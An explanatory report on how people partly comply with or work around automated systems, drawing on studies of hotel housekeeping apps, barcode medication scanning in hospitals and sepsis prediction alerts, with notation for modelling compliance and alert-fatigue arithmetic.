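# Workarounds and partial compliance when people route around automated decisions

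## What workarounds and partial compliance are

Partial compliance means carrying out some of an automated system's recommendations and changing, delaying or ignoring the others. *Working Together* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes an example at a hotel on the West Coast of the United States, based on interviews with 60 people during a three-day visit. Each morning, housekeepers pick up a phone with an app that lists fourteen rooms and the order to clean them in. A housekeeper who prefers a different order taps "come back later" on one room after another until the room she wants comes up. Some clean several rooms before marking them all complete at once, because tapping through the menus takes time. When guests have trashed a room, a manager may help clean it without entering the change in workload. The rooms are clean by evening, but the housekeepers haven't followed the app's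 order, and its record of the day is partly wrong.

The operator is the person whose job is to carry out or approve an automated decision, such as the housekeeper here or a nurse, judge or pilot elsewhere. The recommended decision is the instruction on the screen, and the implemented decision is what the operator does. Baseline practice is what operators do when they don't follow the system, which for many housekeepers means working down the corridor with a paper list. Private information is the relevant facts that the operator has and the system lacks. "The phone doesn't know how dirty the room is," a housekeeper at a California resort with a similar app says in Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*. The decision log is the system's record of what it recommended and what followed.

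Automated recommendations and people's deviations from them form a hybrid system, which determines what happens to the guest, patient or defendant. A vendor can test the app and a hotel can train its staff without anyone examining how the app and staff work together.

### Four kinds of deviation

To override a system is to reject its output through a channel that the system provides and records. The hotel's dispatcher does something close to this all morning. When a guest has hung out a do-not-disturb sign, she uses the software to replace that room on the housekeeper's list with one from a pool of unassigned rooms, and a manager can find the change there afterwards.

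A workaround is an informal way of getting the job done that bypasses the intended use of the system. Marking four rooms complete at once is a workaround. The rooms are clean, but the completion times are wrong, and the supervisors who reprimand housekeepers for it do so with reason, since managers rely on the room record when guests are waiting. The "come back later" trick, which Spektor and colleagues call a tacit workaround, is harder to classify. It uses a button that the app supplies, and the union contract at this hotel gives housekeepers the right to choose their own order. But a tap on that button means "return to this room", and the tap alone doesn't show whether a guest was still asleep or the housekeeper wanted to start elsewhere, so an organisation can permit a deviation and still have no usable record of it.

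In neglect, the operator misses the recommendation, forgets it or lets it lapse, with no alternative plan. One housekeeping manager pasted the same message several times when housekeepers didn't answer. They often said they hadn't heard the notification, and she didn't believe them ("I know what you're doing!"). An unanswered message looks the same whether the housekeeper missed it or ignored it, and the app escalates an unanswered guest request after 15 minutes in both cases.

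In strategic gaming, the operator enters false information into the system to get the output or performance figure they want. The motive may be fear rather than greed. The same California housekeeper must earn 420 "credits" a day, roughly one for each minute that a room should take. She logs the ten-minute breaks that state law requires but works through them because she is afraid of missing the quota. A manager who trusts the log will wrongly conclude that workers can meet the quota and still take their breaks.

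People can game a system without refusing to do the work. Someone who manipulates a productivity metric, for example, may still be packing the boxes. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers under labour-tracking systems, found that the workers' "tricks" were both a form of resistance and a way of complying with what managers wanted.

### How the literature defines a workaround

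The information-systems scholar Steven Alter gives the most inclusive definition in *Theory of Workarounds* (2014), which draws on more than 300 articles. *Theory of Workarounds* defines a workaround as a "goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to an existing way of working, which people make to get past what they see as an obstacle to their goals. A workaround requires an established process or policy, a goal (the organisation's or the worker's own), an obstacle that someone might want to bypass, and the ability to imagine and carry out an alternative. The definition excludes inattention, neglect, accidents and mistakes because they have no goal.

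Alter counts gaming as a workaround and declines to separate honest workarounds from dishonest ones. The examples range from harmless improvisation to fraud. In one of the starker ones, from two New England states in the 1980s, the payment method changed from reimbursing services to paying by diagnosis, and the share of strokes given the more severe and better-paid label then rose from 28 to 72 percent.

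Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, consider this definition too broad. They reviewed the behaviour described in 84 information-systems papers and proposed a narrower definition: when something blocks the designed path, a workaround is "an alternative path to the same goal without completely removing the block". Upgrading a diagnosis for money doesn't qualify, because there was no designed path to that goal.

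The narrower definition is more useful for responding to deviations. If housekeepers mark rooms in batches because data entry is slow, faster data entry removes the reason, but a better billing form will not stop a hospital from preferring the better-paid code. However, applying the definition requires knowing the operator's goal, and some acts serve two goals. Alter cites social workers at a children's agency who logged cases as completed while holding them back for further review. The false entries protected both their clients and their production targets.

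Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk also sort workarounds by what people do with the official system. People may use it in ways it wasn't designed for, bypass it, or use it properly while keeping something else alongside, such as a private spreadsheet. Unlike a parallel spreadsheet, bypassing leaves information missing from the official system. Only one of the 84 papers they reviewed used quantitative methods, so this literature is good on what forms workarounds take and why people resort to them, but weak on how often they occur and whether they do more good than harm.

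An older vocabulary comes from research on automation in cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four relations between people and automated systems. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

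False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose the condition occurs once in 1,000 checks, and the alarm catches it every time but also sounds in 1 percent of the safe cases. The 1,000 checks then yield one true alarm and about ten false ones. It is not irrational for an operator who has learned that about ten in eleven alarms are false to give them less attention, but the habit can still cause harm. In a case that Alter recounts, battery warnings at an AT&T switching station serving New York's airports had been disabled because of false alarms. This was one of several reasons why a manageable power failure grew until it grounded flights for 85,000 passengers.

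Full compliance is not automatically the right goal, because it can include misuse. For example, a crew that follows a broken navigation system has an adherence rate of 100 percent.

### Work as planned and work as done

All these definitions involve a gap between the work that planners imagine and the work that people do, which safety researchers call work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s and gives a reason why the gap never closes. Plans assume certain working conditions, and conditions change. People who plan their own day notice a mismatch quickly and adjust, while people who plan for others, at another time and in another place, get little or late feedback. Whoever sets the priorities in a scheduling app has this problem with every operator who will use it.

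*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a EUROCONTROL white paper on safety in European air traffic, argues that operations succeed because "people can adjust their work so that it matches the conditions", and that obedience to instructions contributes little. This reverses the view of older schools of management, which took the plan to be right and the practice to be a less efficient version of it. The paper observes that if an operation fails once in 10,000 times, safety departments study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes.

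This is a persuasive correction, but it doesn't show that any particular deviation helps, because people make adjustments on bad days as well as good ones. Whoever silenced the battery alarms at AT&T was also adjusting to conditions, and on most days nothing went wrong there either. Showing that a deviation helps requires comparing outcomes with and without it. Hollnagel's own advice is more measured than the slogan. He recommends finding out what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits, rather than forcing practice to fit the plan or simply rewriting the plan to fit practice.

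### Notation

*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) uses r for the recommended decision, a for the implemented decision and x for the context in which the system makes its recommendation. The human response is a probability distribution, P(a | r, x), which gives the probability that the operator does a, given recommendation r in context x. Under full compliance, a equals r with probability 1. If operators ignore the system, the distribution does not depend on r and describes baseline practice. The adherence-rate model compresses the distribution into one number, θ, the probability that the operator carries out a given recommendation.

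Let ℓ(a, x) be the loss when the operator does a in context x. The expected loss from recommending r is then

J(r) = Σₐ P(a | r, x) · ℓ(a, x),

that is, the loss of each possible action weighted by how likely the operator is to take it. Some invented figures show why this matters. A guest is about to arrive, and the loss is the number of minutes that the guest waits. If the app sends the housekeeper straight to the guest's room, five floors away, the wait is zero, but she goes only half the time and otherwise cleans the nearest room, which costs 20 minutes. The expected wait is 10 minutes. If the app lets her finish a small job on the way, the wait is 6 minutes, and she follows that instruction nine times in ten. The expected wait is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4 minutes. The instruction that would be best if everyone obeyed is the worse one to give.

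The context x in the formula contains only the information the system has, so the effects of people's private information look like chance in P. In the data, a housekeeper who skips a room because she has seen a family still packing looks the same as one who skips rooms at random. Estimating P also requires a record of a. Ma and colleagues assume that there are historical records of the implemented actions and that response habits stay the same while those records accumulate. They tested their method on simulated drivers, and the hotel's log might not meet either assumption.

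Decisions that come in sequences are usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the state describes the current situation, such as which rooms are clean, where the housekeeper is, and what time it is. Someone chooses an action, such as which room to clean next. The action brings a reward (a guest gets a room on time) and changes the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy assigns an action to every state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Under partial compliance, the implemented action a affects the next state, whatever the recommendation r was. If a plan assumes that people will follow its first recommendation and they don't, its later steps may be designed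 for states that never occur.

### Three questions for each case

People who comply only partially with an automated system can refuse a decision because they have private information, the software gets in their way, false alarms have made them distrust it, or the decision conflicts with their interests. These causes call for different remedies, even when the refusal looks the same. Whether the system can detect the deviation matters just as much, because a recorded override can be used to correct a model, but a false completion time makes the model less accurate.

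Partial compliance can do worse than both full compliance and having no system at all. Suppose an app tells two housekeepers to swap floors for a morning. If both go, or both stay, someone cleans each floor. If only one goes, both work on the same floor and nobody cleans the other. Partial compliance can also do better than both when operators follow good advice and reject bad advice, but they must be able to tell which is which.

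Several of the best-documented cases involve rules that people wrote in advance, not machine learning. They include the ranking of patients for donated kidneys, collision warnings in airliners, and barcode checks on medicines, which nurses sometimes satisfy by scanning a copy of the patient's wristband. These cases are still relevant to AI because P(a | r, x) does not depend on how the system arrived at r. Fixed rules also make human behavior easier to study, because while the rule stays the same, any change in how operators respond to the same recommendation must come from the people or their circumstances. A learning system can change at the same time as its operators, and it may learn from inaccurate records, such as a log that shows a room as finished at 11:40 when the housekeeper left it at 10:15.

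## Barcode medication scanning in hospitals

Barcode medication administration is a bedside check on whether a nurse is about to give the right drug to the right patient. The software compares barcodes on the drug and the patient with the doctor's order. Hospitals check at this point because mistakes here are hard to catch. A pharmacist may notice a doctor's mistake, and a nurse may notice a pharmacist's, but only the patient is left to notice a nurse's.

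### How the check should work

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe the procedure that American hospitals expect of a nurse:

1. The nurse scans her own badge to log in, collects the drugs, and reads their labels against the patient's electronic medication record.
2. She scans the barcode on each drug's packaging.
3. She scans the barcode on the patient's wristband.
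4. The software compares both codes with the order. The comparison covers what nurses call the five rights: right patient, drug, dose, route and time.
5. If something doesn't match, an alert sounds or appears on the screen. The nurse either changes what she is doing or overrides the alert and gives a reason.
6. She gives the drug and records that she has given it.

Every alert, override and administration goes into a central database, which is the decision log here. If a nurse can't get a scan because the label is torn or the wristband has come off, an official override allows the nurse to enter a reason and still give the drug.

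The scanner identifies tablets and patients solely by their barcodes, so the check works only while each barcode stays attached to the right tablet or patient.

### Fifteen workarounds

Koppel and colleagues studied barcode workarounds from 2003 to 2006 at a 470-bed academic hospital in the Midwest and four East Coast hospitals with 929 beds in total. They could find no full list of these workarounds, so they compiled one using five methods. They made 62 structured observations of nurses giving drugs and shadowed 31 nurses. They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists, nursing leaders and IT directors, some of them at a sixth hospital. Two of the researchers sat in on staff meetings about the system. At the Midwestern hospital, a team of nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers mapped the whole process and identified 202 ways its steps could fail, 92 of which involved barcodes. The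 researchers also analysed the East Coast hospitals' override logs for December 2005.

The table below gives the 15 types of workaround that Koppel and colleagues identified. In the first seven, someone leaves out a step. In the eighth, the nurse does the steps in the wrong order, and in the rest she changes a step or adds one of her own. The last column shows whether the researchers list the log as a source for that workaround.

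| | Workaround | Possible error | Log a source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse scans a drug without reading its name and dose against the medication list | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| 2 | Doctor doesn't check the electronic record for the patient's current drugs | Wrong drug, dose or route; poor monitoring | No |
| 3 | Nurse doesn't read the special conditions for giving the drug | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | No |
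| 4 | Nurse skips the second nurse's check, or the second nurse confirms without looking | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| 5 | Nurse doesn't check for new orders first | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| 6 | Nurse doesn't scan the patient | Wrong patient | Yes |
| 7 | Nurse doesn't scan the drug | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | Yes |
| 8 | Nurse records the drug as given before the patient has taken it | Missed dose | No |
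| 9 | Nurse scans a copy of the wristband barcode | Wrong patient | No |
| 10 | Nurse prepares and carries several patients' drugs at once | Wrong patient | No |
| 11 | Nurse scans a label after taking it off the drug | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| 12 | Nurse scans one package several times instead of scanning each package | Wrong drug or dose | No |
| 13 | Nurse takes the scanner into the room and leaves the cart, with its alarm, in the corridor | Wrong patient | No |
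| 14 | Nurse gives part of a dose and records all of it | Wrong dose, given or recorded | Yes |
| 15 | Nurse mutes the alarm | Wrong patient, drug, dose, route or time | No |

The log helped identify only 3 of the 15 workarounds. Finding the other 12 required watching staff, asking them questions or sitting in on meetings.

The researchers also list 31 probable causes: 11 technological, 3 task-related, 12 organisational, 2 patient-related and 3 environmental. Many are mundane, such as dead batteries, dropped wireless connections and carts too bulky for the patient's room. Scanners beep for almost everything, so a nurse can mistake a wrong-drug warning for a confirmation. A label reminding staff to scan can cover the barcode. The pharmacy may fill a 40-milligram order with two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner accepts only the code for a single 40-milligram tablet. Insulin may be in a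 refrigerator away from the cart, and the patient may be asleep, breastfeeding or under sterile drapes.

Some nurses also trust the system too much and stop reading labels because they expect the alarm to catch any mistake. This is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense.

Technological and organisational causes contribute to all 15 workarounds, task-related causes to 14, and the patient's condition and the surroundings to seven each. Nineteen of the 31 causes contribute to giving a drug without scanning it. A hospital that replaces every failing battery, as one of the systems in the study did, removes only one of many causes.

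### What the override log contains

In this analysis, an override occurs whenever a nurse records a drug as given without a confirming scan, whether the nurse saw a warning and proceeded, couldn't scan, or didn't try.

The four East Coast hospitals logged 307,698 medication administrations in the month. Nurses overrode the drug check in 31,772 of them, or 10.3 percent. That count excludes 1,376 cases that the researchers set aside, mostly because the reason was unclear or the nurse was filling in the chart afterwards. Patients received one or more drugs on 142,203 occasions, and nurses overrode the patient check on 6,035 of those, or 4.2 percent.

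In 24,620 of the medication overrides, more than three-quarters, the nurse reported that the barcode wouldn't scan but didn't say why. In another 5,062, the drug had no readable barcode. Of the patient overrides, 3,631 involved a missing or unreadable wristband, 1,334 involved dead batteries or other equipment problems, and only 98 involved a patient who was asleep, agitated or otherwise occupied.

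These figures come from explanations that nurses typed in or picked from a standard list, much as organ-allocation staff pick a bypass code. "Won't scan" is also the easiest reason for a nurse to give when she hasn't tried. Koppel and colleagues warn that the counts don't show how common each workaround or cause is. Even if nurses report honestly, a manager may learn from the log that scanning often fails but not what to repair.

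Data from the same four hospitals are good evidence that the check catches real mismatches. Between June 2006 and May 2007, 23,828 alerts apparently led nurses to switch to a different drug or patient instead of overriding. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in December 2005. Nurses on these wards dealt with far more failed scans than useful warnings.

### A wristband on the cart

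Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' wristband barcodes on computer carts, doorjambs, clipboards, supply-room walls and the scanners themselves. Some nurses carried copies on belt rings or wore them on a sleeve like bangles.

Suppose a nurse has six patients along a corridor and a cart that has to stay plugged in outside their rooms. She prints a second barcode for each patient and tapes all six to the cart. At eight o'clock she scans a blood-pressure tablet and then the copied barcode for the patient in bed 3. The codes match the order, so no alert sounds. When she confirms the dose, the system records that the patient received the right tablet at the right time, with both scans complete, even though she hasn't yet gone into the room.

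The entry is correct if the nurse takes the tablet to bed 3. But if someone interrupts her and she takes it to bed 4, the patient in bed 3 misses a dose and the patient in bed 4 swallows a drug that nobody ordered for him. The log entry is the same either way, so a doctor who later tries to explain the low blood pressure in bed 4 will find no sign of the tablet in that patient's record.

Suppose a patient has chewed through his wristband, so his nurse asks him his name, gives the drug and enters an override. Her entry is counted among the 4.2 percent recorded as overrides. When another nurse scans a taped copy of a barcode, that entry is counted among the 135,328 occasions on which there was no alert or the nurse heeded one. If every nurse who uses copied barcodes entered overrides instead, the hospital's override rate would rise and its log would become more accurate.

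In the notation of the previous section, the log records a = r when the real a may have been different. Anyone who estimates P(a | r, x) from such a log will overestimate how often people follow the procedure. When a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert, the system records the dismissal, but scanning a copied wristband triggers no alert and so leaves no such record. Koppel and colleagues did not count how often nurses used copies, so the size of the error in the log is unknown.

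The same thing can happen with the barcode on the drug. *Implement Strategies to Prevent Persistent Medication Errors and Hazards* (2024), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), calls this proxy scanning and describes a case. A doctor had ordered Suprep, a drink that empties the bowel before a colonoscopy. The nurse had picked up NaturaLyte, an acid concentrate for dialysis machines, and called the pharmacy after several failed attempts to scan it. A pharmacist sent up a label with the barcode for Suprep, without looking at the container or sending a new one. The nurse scanned the patient's armband and the label, then gave the patient the NaturaLyte. The patient died the next morning.

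The failed scans were an accurate sign that the container was wrong. But nurses see failed scans every day, and in the East Coast logs the usual explanation was a bad barcode or an unreliable scanner. This is another example of the base-rate problem, in which people get good at bypassing failures because most of them are harmless. The nurse in this case concealed nothing and asked for help, but the pharmacist's help turned a failed check into a passed one. ISMP recommends that pharmacists look at any product that won't scan and never send a label on its own, and that nurses scan the manufacturer's barcode where there is one.

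### Whether workarounds cause errors

Koppel and colleagues list the errors that each workaround makes possible, but they did not measure errors or harm. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) measured errors by direct observation of 5,793 administrations to 1,230 patients in Dutch hospitals. The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95 percent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

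The odds ratio of 3.06 compares the odds of an error, and the error rates themselves differ by a smaller factor. Suppose 10 percent of administrations without a workaround contained an error, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.06 gives about 1 to 3, or an error in roughly 25 percent of administrations with a workaround.

*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), a second paper on the same data, describes how the team collected them. Three pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses at four hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the students were recording. The nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 administrations, or 62.7 percent (the abstract of the 2018 paper gives 66 percent). In 36 percent of these cases the workaround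 was procedural, such as not scanning at all, and in 28 percent it concerned the patient scan, typically because the patient had no wristband.

The association is strong, but there are reasons to doubt that the workarounds caused most of the errors. According to the 2018 paper, 78 percent of the errors were omissions, meaning the patient didn't get the drug. Unordered drugs made up 8 percent and wrong doses 6 percent. A bedside scan mainly checks drugs the nurse has brought, and is much less useful when a drug never arrives. An empty drawer could easily cause both a break in procedure and a missed dose.

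Workload may also contribute to both workarounds and medication errors, since an overloaded nurse may skip scans and forget doses. In the 2020 paper, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer, and 3.60 times as high on the evening round as on the early morning one. Statistical adjustment can only account for the pressures that observers record. The students had instructions to intervene if they saw a potentially dangerous error, but never had to. The Dutch data give hospitals good reason to treat workarounds as a warning sign, but don't show that forbidding them would remove two-thirds of the errors.

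Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021), in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, observed 44 nurses giving 884 drugs to 213 patients on two wards of a 700-bed Norwegian hospital. The nurses left 29 percent of the drugs and 20 percent of the wristbands unscanned. Some nurses said they were using the scanner only because someone was watching, so they probably skipped more scans when unobserved.

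Of the 884 drugs, 688 had a barcode, and nurses scanned 625 of these, or 91 percent. Of the 259 drugs they didn't scan, 196, about three-quarters, had no barcode. Supplying the barcodes was partly the nurses' own work. On these wards, nurses on an earlier shift filled the patients' drawers and printed and attached labels to drugs that came without them. Some kept expired labels for later use to save printing new ones, and shortcuts like this left the next shift with missing barcodes.

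For 11 of the 213 patients, about 5 percent, scanning also stopped a nurse from giving a wrong drug that someone had put in the drawer. This is direct evidence that skipping the scan can let a wrong drug reach a patient, although Mulac and colleagues did not measure how many errors got through when nurses skipped it. The hospital couldn't have calculated this number from its own records either, because its system provided no override logs or scanning statistics.

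Reviews of before-and-after studies generally agree with the Norwegian result. Van der Veen (2018), in *Information technology and medication safety*, cites a review in which three studies found significantly fewer administration errors after hospitals introduced barcodes and one found significantly more, partly because of workarounds and poor training. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (2025), the protocol for a British evaluation, draws on four systematic reviews, which suggest that the technology may reduce errors in drug, dose, patient and route but has little effect on timing errors. Results vary so much between studies that the effect may depend on how hospitals install the system and how staff use it.

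ECRI's *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns 2024* (2024) ranks barcode workarounds second. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, and its affiliate ISMP examined 4,446 reports of technology-related medication problems from 2019, of which 2,915 (66 percent) involved scanning. Scanning trouble is therefore common among reported problems, but these reports don't show how often workarounds or harm occur. A report of a "scanning issue" may describe a broken scanner that nobody worked around, and someone who tapes barcodes to a cart has little reason to report it.

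### Fixes that stay local

Researchers had begun to describe this pattern before Koppel's study. In *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (2004), Ash, Berg and Coiera divided the errors that hospital software encourages into those made when entering or retrieving information and those that arise because the software disrupts how staff communicate and coordinate. They blamed much of the second group on designs that treat hospital work as a predictable sequence of steps, when in practice people interrupt each other all day. The barcode procedure is such a sequence, and a sleeping patient or a half-dose can disrupt it.

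In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Tucker and Edmondson explained why such breaks persist. A nurse who meets an obstacle usually does whatever gets the patient cared for and then moves on, which they call first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving, which they found was rare, also deals with the cause, if only by telling someone who could remove it. First-order problem solving is competent, but the people responsible for the obstacle never hear about it.

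On the Norwegian wards, drugs were missing from the drawers of 80 patients. For 55 of them, the nurse ran back to the medication room, which was far away, and then gave the drug. The other 25 did not get the drug during the round. When a nurse fetches a missing drug, the record shows that the patient received it, and the shift that left the drawer incomplete has no reason to change anything.

Silence is only part of the explanation, since a problem can be widely known in a hospital and still be missing from its data. Koppel and colleagues write that the workarounds they found were neither rare nor secret. Staff often reported them, vendors knew of many, and committees routinely discussed them. But no one had the authority to act, because oversight of the system was spread across many wards and services.

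Nurses also work around error reporting. Debono and colleagues reviewed research on nurses in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (2013) and found workarounds involving barcode systems, electronic prescribing, infusion pumps and health records. In one study, nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. Relias Media's *Stopping workarounds means changing culture*, an undated trade article, describes an organisation that surveyed its nurses about medication workarounds and got hardly any replies because the nurses expected either punishment or no action. This is only an anecdote, but both expectations would also discourage second-order problem solving.

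Blijleven and colleagues later drew on this literature to develop the SEWA framework (2019), a method for analysing workarounds in electronic health records. The analyst identifies which part of the work system, such as the software, the task or the organisation, prompted the workaround, then asks whether it was avoidable, whether people repeat it, whether it leads to further workarounds, and how it affects safety, effectiveness and efficiency. The answers are fairly clear for the barcodes on the cart. A cordless scanner would remove much of the reason for them, and the nurse repeats the workaround on every round. It saves her time but can harm patients and mislead whoever reads the record.

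### Hazards or repairs

Safety bodies tend to describe barcode workarounds as unsafe practices. ECRI blames badly configured systems, as well as staff who lack training or don't appreciate what scanning is for. Others, who draw heavily on the work-as-done tradition, argue that nurses are repairing a bad design and that patients would be worse off if they stopped.

In the Dutch data, workarounds had a large association with the number of patients per nurse but no significant association with nurses' experience, which suggests that ignorance and carelessness are not the main cause. The missing barcodes in Norway and more recent studies also suggest that the design is at fault. On the children's wards studied in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), the wristband printers often failed, other staff took the laptops for other tasks, and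 spilled liquid medicine made labels unreadable. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of interview and observation studies, also found that a poor fit between the technology and clinical work undermined the benefits.

Following the rule can also be worse than working around it. Koppel and colleagues mention waking patients to scan their wristbands before giving an intravenous drug, and delaying an urgent drug for a scan. They conclude that a workaround may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous.

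Research on intravenous infusions in England tests the idea of skilled repair more directly, though without barcodes. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* (2018) reports at least one departure from local procedure or documentation rules in 961 of 2,008 infusions. The rate ranged from 9.9 percent at one hospital trust to 100 percent at another, which is hard to explain by the character of individual nurses. A companion study, *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (2018), recorded some of the reasons. Nurses gave fluids before anyone had prescribed them because no doctor was available. Several times they judged a prescription inaccurate and gave what they thought was the correct version without getting the order changed. In one of these cases the nurse wrongly changed a prescription that was unusual but correct.

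These nurses often knew something that the written order left out, and they used it for the patient's benefit. But they also "corrected" a prescription that was already right, in the same way as the wrong ones. Asking the prescriber would have shown which prescriptions were wrong, and a corrected order would have left an accurate record.

The repair view is therefore right about why most workarounds happen, but it overstates what some of them achieve. A barcode scan lets the nurse give the drug and confirms that the drug and patient are the right ones. A nurse who asks a patient's name and enters an override can still give the drug and confirm the match, though the check is somewhat weaker. Scanning a barcode on the cart lets a nurse give the drug without that confirmation, yet the record shows that she made it. Both nurses may have equally good reasons, since neither chose the cart or the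 staffing.

*Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes an American unit where compliance was 58, 33 and 50 percent in the first three months of 2024. The project set each nurse a goal of scanning both wristband and drug at least 95 percent of the time. With rates that low, a push for more scanning is reasonable, and there is no evidence that nurses there faked scans. But nurses can meet such a target by scanning copied barcodes, while an honest override lowers their rate. If a hospital raises the target without fixing the printers and carts, it gives nurses a reason to scan copies instead of using overrides.

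Koppel and colleagues recommend combining the logs with regular observation on the wards, and coaching staff instead of punishing them. On design, they say that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026), pharmacists at a children's hospital described scanning that met this standard. They said it saved them time because it could replace a manual double-check by a colleague. On the Norwegian wards, by contrast, the scanner was wired to a laptop on a bulky cart, and nurses with only one tablet to give a patient often left the cart in the corridor.

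## Sepsis predictions that clinicians dismiss

Unlike a barcode scan, which checks a code against an order, a sepsis alert is a prediction about a patient's condition, so the person at the bedside may have better evidence than the software. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, following protocol, told nurse Adam Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys might not clear the fluid, and warned that the fluid could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but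 Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart acted on having seen the catheter, which the instruction to give fluids did not take into account. As the magazine reports it, he objected to the fluids, not the prediction, and the woman may well have had sepsis. A log entry recording only that staff did not follow the alert would make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. The account is Hart's own, the hospital declined to discuss the case, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done.

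### From a score to the bedside

A sepsis prediction model uses a patient's electronic record to estimate the chance that the patient has sepsis or will soon develop it. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The early signs are easy to miss. In an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise describes a patient whose heart rate goes from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125 over six hours. Only the last reading sets off an ordinary alarm. A model can pick up the trend earlier and combine it with a borderline fever and an old wound infection.

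Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sells one of the most widely used sepsis prediction models. Its second version draws on age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs and procedures. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version at four American health systems. The software gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above a threshold the hospital chooses can trigger an alert. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

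Sepsis alerts often appear as pop-ups. At the two Houston emergency departments studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), a pop-up interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the chart of a patient whose risk score was above the threshold. The quickest way back to the chart is to close the pop-up, and if the software requires a reason, any reason is enough. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an early pop-up at Duke University's hospital appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications. Each cancellation is recorded as an override, but the record doesn't show whether the clinician had examined the patient or just wanted to read the chart.

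Clinicians can also acknowledge an alert and carry on as before, perhaps out of neglect or because the patient is already on antibiotics. Even acknowledgement may be rare. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 percent of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. However, the paper Mirugwe cites for this figure compares early warning scores, so the number needs confirmation.

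Open resistance is more useful to a hospital because it reaches people who can change the system. The University of Michigan paused its Epic alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many, according to EHRIntelligence. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser says it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

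### The arithmetic of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts when the alerts are frequent and mostly uninformative. It can look like carelessness, but much of it follows from three numbers. Prevalence, π, is the share of patients who have the condition. Sensitivity, s, is the share of those patients for whom the alert goes off. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of patients without the condition for whom it also goes off. The probability that a flagged patient has the condition, called the positive predictive value or PPV, is

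PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

In the Michigan data from Wong and colleagues, 4.1 percent of patients had sepsis (π). The researchers set the threshold so that the model flagged 60 percent of the patients with sepsis (s), and it then also flagged 17 percent of those without it (f). In a group of 1,000 patients, 41 have sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them, along with about 163 of the other 959. Of these 188 flagged patients, 13 percent have sepsis.

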